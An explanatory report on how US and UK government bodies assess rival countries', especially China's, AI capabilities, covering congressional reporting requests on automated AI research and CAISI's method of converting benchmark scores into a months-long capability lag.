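# How governments assess rival countries' AI capabilities, and why they are starting to track automated AI research

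## What does it mean to assess a rival's AI, and who does it?

Assessing a rival's AI means estimating how capable another country's AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and how they compare with one's own. The United States and China are the main case, since companies in the two countries build almost all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date). Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and other data. They can write, reason, produce computer code and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

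Governments want these assessments because policy depends on them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, says officials face questions such as how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, and what the answer means for export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. More recently, members of the US Congress have asked specifically about China's progress towards AI that does AI research.

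### Four meanings of "capability"

"AI capability" can mean at least four things, so people who say China trails in AI and people who say it leads may both be right.

Assessing a rival's AI usually means judging what the country's best models can do. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China was several months or more behind the United States on that measure (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

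Others mean the inputs: chips, electricity, skilled people and money. Chips provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Inputs are often a better guide to next year's models than to today's. Chan's figures show the United States far ahead on money. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The two countries are much closer on skilled people. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them work in the United States.

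How widely people and firms use AI is another separate matter. A middling model used in thousands of factories may do more for an economy than an excellent one that few can afford. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services. If he is right, comparing the two countries' best models does not measure China's progress on what its policymakers care about more.

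The remaining part of an assessment is military use, meaning whether armed forces have built AI into their weapons, planning and intelligence work, and whether it works there. Public evidence is thinnest on this part. Chan discusses chips and adoption for pages but has only one sentence on the efforts of China's military and security agencies to use AI for defence and attack. The strength of a country's civilian models is not a reliable guide either, because an army may be slow to adopt them and some military tasks, such as spotting vehicles in aerial images, use much smaller systems.

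These measures can diverge widely, as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model scored highest on almost every test, with the widest margins in software engineering and hacking tasks. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. By the following April, Chan reported, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

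Even "adoption" needs careful interpretation. CAISI listed it among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Download figures leave out most of the top American models because they can't be downloaded. Their makers sell access instead, and earn far more from it than their Chinese competitors do.

### How a tester examines a model

Most published comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred faulty programs to repair, with automatic checks that each repair works. CAISI tested DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The private ones matter because a developer may have trained its model, knowingly or not, on tasks published online. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article, reports that CAISI has since used an internal test called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in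 a different programming language.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To work through a long task, it needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a budget. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so testers have to try several to find the most a rival's model can do. IFP, which uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing, adds that staff also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

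The tests someone can run on a model depend mainly on their access to it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. If the developer doesn't share the weights, outsiders can only send requests to its servers. The developer can log or refuse those requests, or change the model during a test.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A foreign government can copy the files and test the model offline, without asking permission or revealing which dangerous abilities it is looking for. It can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and then test what it can do. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most top American ones do not, so the US government can examine China's released models more easily than the Chinese government can examine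 America's. Published weights don't show how much the training cost or whether the developer has kept back a better model.

Distillation makes scores harder to interpret. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A distilled model may well be as good as its score suggests, but its developer might struggle to improve it further without a newer model to distill from. American companies accuse several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation cannot account for all of China's progress.

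### The government testing bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused it on national security and foreign developments. The following month, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

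The center is now officially called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that sets out its mandate. The name changed after a September 2026 executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so the mandate still covers the same technology.

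Under that mandate, CAISI leads assessments of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also looks for security flaws, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger). These tasks cover the best models and their use. They cover inputs only if one reads "competition" broadly, and none concerns foreign armed forces.

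CAISI has more access to American models than to Chinese ones. Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to submit models before release, and some of the versions they submit have few or no safeguards. The Chinese models that CAISI has evaluated, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists for April 2026, are open-weight models that anyone could have tested.

CAISI does all this on a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and IFP puts the total at about $15 million by also counting a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at roughly $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about forty people if none of it went to computers. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned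 to it in the Action Plan.

CAISI's legal status is also unsettled. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law. FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say what the centre would need.

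It is uncertain whether the public will keep seeing CAISI's results. Senator Ted Budd's office issued *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 30 June. In November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It is unclear how complete the stop is, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released only on 16 June.

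Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money. Officials may also be tempted to overstate findings about China. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates", but a test of one Chinese company's models cannot establish that.

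Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to understand the risks of advanced AI wherever it is developed, so comparisons between countries are mostly a by-product. For example, it has published a comparison of the hacking abilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with those of closed models.

The AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which is consistent with the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI receives about an eighth as much. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards.

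UK AISI tests leading models before release. When Anthropic held back its model Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It is less clear how much the institute knows about how models are developed. It claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both may be true if they refer to different companies or levels of detail. The institute has no regulatory power to demand more information. It publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies.

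### Intelligence agencies and outside researchers

Intelligence agencies can investigate a rival's unreleased models, undeclared data centres and armed forces, which testers cannot. They use the traditional methods of intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. They publish little of what they learn because a precise finding can expose its source, and outsiders cannot check the general statements they do publish.

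CAISI's mandate reflects this division of labour. It leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. A rapid-response group under CAISI, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), also draws on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. IFP would also like a better-funded CAISI to advise the agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects.

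A bill before Congress would expand the NSA's domestic role by requiring American developers to let the agency examine powerful models, and to tell it about their training, before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill's co-author, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill concerns domestic safety, but it would also affect comparisons with China, because a government cannot tell how far behind a rival is without knowing what its own country's most advanced models can do.

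Researchers outside government work mostly from public material and publish most of their findings and methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects benchmark results and estimates how much compute went into individual models. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report gathers figures on models, investment, research and use, and Chan took one of the charts in his testimony from it. Other people can check and correct this work, which they cannot do with a classified estimate. But companies control much of the information available to these researchers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded from an expert workshop in July 2025 that public evidence on AI's role in AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy,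 voluntary" company disclosures.

### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

CSET uses "AI R&D" to mean scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and it counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. Automation is therefore a matter of degree. An engineer who lets a model write the code for an experiment has automated a small part of the work. Under full automation, a system would choose the question, run the experiment and judge the result without human involvement.

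Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves its successor, which is then better at making the next improvement. Automated AI research does not necessarily start this loop. For example, a model that discovers how to run chatbots at half the cost has done AI research, but it has not become more capable. A loop starts only if the results go into a new model that is better at AI research, rather than just cheaper to run or more knowledgeable about law. The loop can also fade out if each round yields a smaller gain than the last. People may stay involved throughout, setting the goals and approving each training run, so the claim that the loop runs without people needs separate evidence.

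Politicians tend to merge these ideas. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, uses "Recursive Self Improvement" for systems that "could build themselves without human control". The UK AISI letter he was drawing on kept the ideas further apart. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, which is automation, and inferred that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The strength of that inference is disputed. Experts at CSET's workshop disagreed on whether more automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off, and CSET warned that new data might not settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about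 how AI research works.

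## What has the US Congress asked a review of China's AI to contain?

In April 2026 the Appropriations Committee of the US House of Representatives, which drafts the yearly bills that fund federal agencies, asked the State Department for a report on China's AI. The request came with the 2027 spending bill for diplomacy, foreign aid and international security. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*, the report would be due 180 days after the bill becomes law. It would cover China's "progress using independent, publicly available benchmarks to achieve autonomous research capability" and its progress towards AI that can "self-improve performance without human intervention". It would also have to compare Chinese systems with American ones over the same period.

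The committee had never before included provisions on Chinese AI in its foreign affairs spending measure. But Congress had already asked another agency to assess Chinese models, and some members want a much longer report than this one.

### What each phrase would require

The wording is loose in places. The committee presumably means that the department should use benchmarks to measure how close China has come to achieving research capability, but the text literally describes China using benchmarks to achieve it.

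"Progress" implies change over time, so the department would need scores from at least two dates, on the same tasks and preferably in the same harness. That is feasible for open-weight models, because anyone who kept the files can still run an old version. A company that offers a model only through its own servers may have withdrawn the older version, in which case the department would have to rely on scores recorded at the time.

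"Independent" probably means independent of the developer whose model is being tested. That would exclude a benchmark that DeepSeek wrote for its own models, but it is less clear whether it would exclude one written by an American competitor. Even when a benchmark is independent, the test may not be, because developers often run outside benchmarks on their own models and publish the results. The department would have to decide whether to accept those scores.

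The phrase "publicly available" would exclude CAISI's internal tests, such as PortBench, at least as the basis for this part of the report. Members of Congress could ask someone else to repeat a measurement made with public tests, but developers may have trained their models on the tasks.

"Autonomous research capability" is harder to turn into a test. The committee doesn't specify AI research, so a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments by itself could qualify, although the mention of self-improvement suggests that the committee has AI research in mind. It also doesn't set a threshold. The department could count a model that completes a well-specified experiment in a few hours, or it could require full automation. Depending on the threshold, it could conclude that both countries already have the capability or that neither does.

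"Self-improve performance" is even looser, because the committee doesn't say what the system should get better at. If a model rewrote its own harness and then scored higher on a coding test, its performance would have improved. But the department could not report this as recursive self-improvement, because the model's weights would be unchanged and it would not have built a successor.

The condition "without human intervention" is hard to test with benchmarks. In a typical benchmark run, nobody helps the model once it has started, but people chose the task, wrote the scoring rule and set the budget. A high score shows that the model can work alone on a task someone has prepared for it. It is weak evidence on whether engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek have stopped setting goals and approving training runs. Evidence of that would have to come from the companies' own accounts, from current or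 former employees, or from intelligence.

Comparing models "during the same period" is sensible because it stops the department from comparing a new Chinese model with a year-old American one. But the department would still have to choose whether to date a model by its completion or its release. The choice matters when a company holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. CAISI's pre-release tests of American models might not help, because the State Department might not be free to use those results in a report built on public evidence.

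The State Department would almost certainly need help with all this. It has been cutting staff, and CAISI, which has the testers, belongs to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) reports that a 2025 reorganisation cut 1,680 positions, while roughly 400 people were hired to take over work from USAID, the aid agency that the administration dismantled. The easiest course would be to reuse scores that groups such as METR and Epoch AI have already published. That would meet the "independent" and "publicly available" requirements, but the department's review would have the same gaps as those groups' coverage of Chinese models.

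### Naming leaders and comparing safety

The committee also wants the department to identify Chinese companies that are "specific AI leaders". The department would first have to decide how to measure leadership. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips, so it would rank near the top of a list based on hardware but might rank much lower on one based on the best language models. The choice could also affect the companies, because investors and the officials who write export restrictions might treat the government's list as guidance.

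Another part of the report would compare how the two countries approach "AI safety, ethical considerations, and security risks". This means examining laws, government policy and company practice, which benchmarks don't measure. The State Department is better suited to this part than to the technical one, because its diplomats already follow Chinese regulation and talk to Chinese officials.

### The initiative on verification

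Separately, the committee plans to fund work on checking what other countries do with AI. The initiative would develop "geopolitical strategies and verification frameworks" for advanced AI development by foreign adversaries, which the committee does not name. The Star reported that the initiative would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements".

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. In nuclear arms control, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases because both governments had agreed in advance to let them. Verification requires evidence that both sides accept, gathered in a way that would catch cheating without exposing too many secrets. A government can assess a rival without its consent, using anything it manages to learn, and the assessment can be useful even if it is only roughly right. An agreement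 to limit self-improving AI would be especially difficult to verify, since the forbidden work could take place inside a company's data centre and never result in a public model.

The idea predates the April request. H.R. 5300, a 2025 US House bill, lists a study on "geopolitical strategies and verification frameworks" for advanced AI, in almost the same words as the request. Outside government, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium on AI verification, co-led by CAISI. The committee's initiative differs from both by focusing on adversaries, though a working agreement would presumably subject American companies to the same checks.

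### Is the request in the bill or in the committee's report?

The House Appropriations Committee produced both the bill, H.R. 8595, and House Report 119-631, *Report from the Committee on Appropriations to accompany H.R. 8595* (2026). Committees use such reports to explain their bills and give agencies more detailed instructions. The State Department's obligations depend on which of the two documents contains the request.

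The Star attributes the request to the draft bill, but it is probably in House Report 119-631, judging by the style of the quoted passages. They include the committee's view that American leadership in AI is "a critical pillar of national security and economic prosperity", and a promise to "support" an initiative. Committees often write like this in their reports and seldom in the text of a law, though the style of a few quotations is not proof.

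Unlike the report, the bill can become law. Lawmakers can also enforce a demand in a bill by withholding money. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8595* (2026), for instance, gives the State Department $10 million for official hospitality but withholds a quarter of it until the Secretary of State testifies about the department's budget. A request that appears only in a committee report has no comparable enforcement, but agencies usually comply because the same committee will decide on their funding the following year.

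Congress can also strengthen report language when it settles the final version of a spending act. It did so for 2026 through the explanatory statement that accompanied the final act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. Instructions in the House report stood unless the statement expressly negated them, and agencies were required to submit the reports requested there. Opinions and observations remained the House committee's alone unless the statement endorsed them. If Congress repeats this formula for 2027, it will expect the State Department to write the AI report even if the Senate has never voted on the wording, but the sentence about a "critical pillar" would create no duty.

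### Where the request stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 27 on 28 April, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 National Security, Department of State Appropriations Act* (2026). The House passed it by 217 to 209 on 15 July. Legis1 reported that hours earlier, all 209 Democrats who voted had backed a failed attempt to send the bill back to committee.

These votes are poor evidence of what members think about the AI request. The Democratic amendments the committee rejected in April dealt with issues such as Gaza, immigration and abortion. The committee's announcement covers dozens of provisions, including $400 million for countering Chinese influence, but does not mention AI.

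As of mid-October, the bill had not become law. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap that funds agencies, mostly at 2026 levels, until 11 December. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate could write its own version and negotiate with the House, or take up H.R. 8595 and amend it. Congressional leaders could also fold the bill into a larger package, extend the stopgap, or let funding lapse.

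The AI report would be due 180 days after a 2027 act is enacted, so it depends mainly on whether one passes at all. If the act passed on 11 December, the report would be due in early June 2027. If Congress instead funded the rest of the year through stopgaps, the 180 days would not begin, and the request would probably lapse unless lawmakers included it in a stopgap.

The Senate may also prefer different language. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) reviewed the AI provisions in both chambers' spending bills and found that the House justified more of its AI spending with hawkish language on China. The Senate had more AI provisions, 65 to the House's 44, and was more generous in some areas, including funding for NIST.

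### The instruction to NIST

NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, already had a similar task. Its 2026 appropriation allocated $10 million and directed it to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's frontier models and estimate the gap between American and Chinese progress in AI. Unlike the request to the State Department, this one came with an act that is already law, which the House Science Committee (2026) identifies as Division A of Public Law 119-74.

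Pressure for this work had been growing since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. That May, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), one Republican and one Democrat, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to expand the role of what was then the AI Safety Institute so that the government would get better at "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's AI progress. Lutnick's new mandate for the institute and the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models followed that summer.

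The Action Plan is an executive policy, so a president can drop it without Congress. It also has a commercial side. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the think tank CNAS, observed at the time that the administration was moving from restriction as its main approach towards promoting American AI abroad. Evaluations that find weaknesses in Chinese models could help sell American ones, which is one reason to want the methods published too. The appropriation gave the work a firmer basis by adding money and an instruction from Congress, but only for one fiscal year.

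The House Appropriations Committee sent the corresponding bill for 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House on 15 May with report 119-652. NIST's instructions for 2027 will depend on what Congress keeps from the bill, the report and the Senate's counterpart. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would have NIST monitor self-improving AI.

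### The China AI Power Report Act

The US Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* is the most detailed of these proposals. Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in August 2026; a House version dates from November 2025. The Senate text would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to report within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three more years, in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office.

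The bill lists 16 topics. Five cover the stages of making a chip: AI chip design, factories for processors, factories for memory, manufacturing equipment, and design software. Three more cover China's total computing capacity, its remote use of computers in other countries, and the diversion of American chips to China in breach of export controls. The remaining topics are:

- the AI models most relevant to US national security
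- AI research
- public funding and investment
- humanoid robots
- widely used applications
- regulation
- China's role in setting international standards
- the effectiveness of American export controls

Many of the topics require figures that companies guard closely. For chip factories, the secretaries would have to report monthly output and yield (the share of chips that work). They would also have to say what equipment each factory uses, where it came from, and which export rules applied to the purchase. For humanoid robots, they would report prices, components and the number in use, including in the armed forces.

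The topic on models includes automated AI R&D. The secretaries would evaluate each model's hacking ability, understanding of biology and ability to "substantially automate or accelerate artificial intelligence research", and compare the model with the most advanced American ones. They would also report how much compute went into training it, which chips the developer used and how the developer obtained them, and how far the army, the surveillance services and civilian industries use the model.

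This wording is easier to work with than the House committee's. It names AI research and treats automation as a matter of degree, so the secretaries could report that a model speeds up part of the work without deciding whether the model needs people at all. They could use intelligence and CAISI's private tests as well as public benchmarks, and the bill directs them to draw on existing intelligence products where they can. The wording covers both closed and open-weight models, although there would be less evidence on the closed ones.

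The public might not see the assessment of automated research, however, because it could go entirely into a classified annex, which the bill allows. The main report must be unclassified, but the bill requires it to cover only three things: China's production of AI chips in the past year, its projected production for the next, and the spread of Chinese AI technology to other countries. Even this information can be withheld to protect intelligence sources.

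| Request | Who reports | On what | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee's request, April 2026 | State Department | Progress towards autonomous research and self-improvement, leading companies, approaches to safety, comparison with US systems | Once, 180 days after enactment | House passed the bill on 15 July 2026; not law by mid-October |
| NIST appropriation for 2026 | NIST, through CAISI | Capabilities and vulnerabilities of Chinese frontier models, and the gap with the United States | Work funded for fiscal 2026 | Law |
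| China AI Power Report Act (Senate text) | Secretaries of Commerce and State | 16 topics, about half of them on chips and computing power | Within 180 days, then yearly for three years | House version from November 2025; Senate version introduced in August 2026 |

If both the House committee's request and the Power Report Act took effect, the State Department would have to report on some of the same topics twice. Husted and Warner's bill would require the secretaries to avoid duplicating other federal work. Under the rules for the 2026 spending act, however, agencies needed approval from the appropriations committees to answer several reporting requirements in a single document. If Congress keeps that rule, the department would need the same approval to combine the two reports.

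### Why one request is about models and another about chips

The difference probably depends largely on how lawmakers want to use the answers. Officials who run export controls need to know which factories are expanding, which foreign machines those factories depend on and how many chips arrive through smuggling. The Power Report Act would give them this information, and its last topic would require the secretaries to identify loopholes and recommend ways to close them. The bill would also send the report to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversee export controls. The House committee had advanced 20 new export-control measures the week before the April request became public.

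A finding that a Chinese model can do AI research on its own is more useful as a warning, or as preparation for talks, than as a basis for restrictions, because it does not identify a particular machine or company to restrict. In such talks, American diplomats would have to say what they want China to limit. These uses fit a request to the State Department and the committee's interest in verification.

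A government would need both kinds of report, because chips are a better guide to future models than to current ones. If it counted only chips, it could miss a Chinese developer using AI to get better results from the chips it had. If it relied only on public scores, it might not notice a large increase in China's computing power until the first models trained with it came out.

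## How is the difference between two countries' models turned into months?

The claim that China is eight months behind in AI describes a capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and the other country's best model matching it. Testers estimate the lag from test results. They record which tasks each model solves, turn the results into an ability score, and look for the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's current score.

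For example, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and on 1 May put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

### Running the tests

CAISI ran V4 Pro's published weights on its own cloud servers. A tester who does this can set the model up badly and wrongly conclude that the model is weak. CAISI therefore used the settings DeepSeek recommends and repeated a test for which DeepSeek had published a score, GPQA-Diamond, and the results matched. This is good evidence that the model was answering questions properly, but weaker evidence that it was working properly on long tasks with tools, which GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve.

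CAISI then tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro happened to do badly. Two of the nine, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are held-out benchmarks, which means that developers have not had the tasks to train on. These are the scores for V4 Pro and two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

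| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | Rewrite tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and PhD-level questions | 74% | 72% | 79% |
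| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 94% | 99% |
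| **Ability score** | | | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

For the hacking and software tests, which take many steps, CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and a fixed budget of "weighted tokens", set at one million for PortBench and the hacking challenges and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Input tokens count for much less than output tokens, which count in full, partly because a model working in steps reads the same text repeatedly.

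A budget in tokens ignores differences in price between models. At the companies' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). For the same money, someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times as long. CAISI, which reports cost separately, found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare. This reverses CAISI's September 2025 finding, reported by NIST, that an American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less.

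### How CAISI combines the scores

The table has no obvious overall result, because V4 Pro equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but trails it by 39 percentage points on hacking. An average of the nine percentages would fall whenever CAISI replaced an old benchmark with a harder one, even if the models had not changed.

It uses item response theory (IRT) instead, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from who solved what. Here the models are the test-takers and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability θ (theta) and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

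p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model solves the task half the time. The probability rises towards 100% as ability increases relative to difficulty, and falls towards zero as ability decreases. The "one parameter" is difficulty, the only way tasks can differ in this version. More complex versions account for lucky guesses, or for some tasks separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. CAISI says it preferred the simple version partly because it predicts results well.

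CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones that V4 Pro's table leaves out. A computer searches for the values that best fit those results. A task that only the strongest models solve comes out as difficult. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare two models that took different tests, provided the tests are linked through other models that took both. It can also estimate a score from part of a test, which is how CAISI got V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges after the model attempted only a sample of them.

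The weighting involves a judgement. Each of the five domains counts equally, as does each benchmark within a domain, so V4 Pro's weak result on one puzzle test counts as much as its near-perfect results on three mathematics tests.

### A worked example

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores matter. These differences are easiest to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1.

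In the formula above, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing GPT-5.5's odds by V4 Pro's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities. The formula therefore implies that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds on every task, hard or easy.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. Three to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. Now take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, which means it succeeds 12.5 times out of 13.5, or about 93% of the time. (Three is a rounded figure. CAISI has since described the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which makes the advantage about 14 times, but the answer is still 93%.)

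The same 460 points produce a different gap in success rates on other tasks. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, but only about 99% of the time where V4 Pro already succeeds 90% of the time. This is why it is hard to tell which model is better from tests that both nearly max out, such as the mathematics ones.

The example also seems to clash with the table. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, close to half, but GPT-5.5 scored 79%, well short of 93%. Part of the explanation is that a model scoring 46% may solve some tasks every time and others never, rather than having about an even chance on each. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither does, reduce the difference between their scores.

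A single ability score is also a simplification. GPT-5.5 ties with V4 Pro on one test and more than doubles its score on another, which should not happen if its advantage were the same everywhere. V4 Pro's score of 800 is best understood as a weighted compromise between its ability in mathematics, which is close to the frontier, and its ability in hacking, which is far from it.

### From ability to a date

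To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from that country, and it fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart between Chinese and American models at the same level of ability. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is at about the same level as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it is about eight months behind. The American line also tends to run about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

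V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in the roughly eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would shift the estimated lag by only about two weeks.

The choice of tests probably matters more. In an earlier evaluation (CAISI, 2025), GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. V4 Pro beat all four scores. Unless CAISI changed its settings greatly between the two evaluations, V4 Pro's overall match with GPT-5 must come from weaker results on other tests, presumably the hacking tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A tester who used only the four shared benchmarks would have reported a shorter lag, as would one who relied on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, where V4 Pro looks about as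 good as American models that were only two months old.

### The same lag can hide a larger difference

A lag in months measures how long ago the leader's models were as capable as the follower's are now. It doesn't measure how much the leader's models have improved since then. If the leader starts improving faster, the follower can stay eight months behind while the difference in capability grows.

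As a rough illustration using CAISI's scores, suppose that V4 Pro had come out in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 did. It would have come out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points below Opus 4.6, which would have had three times its odds of solving any given task. By late April the lag was eight months, but GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, with 12.5 times the odds. The lag had grown by a third, while the difference in points had more than doubled.

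The same thing has happened over a longer period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about 8 points, compared with a little over 4 at the pace before the acceleration.

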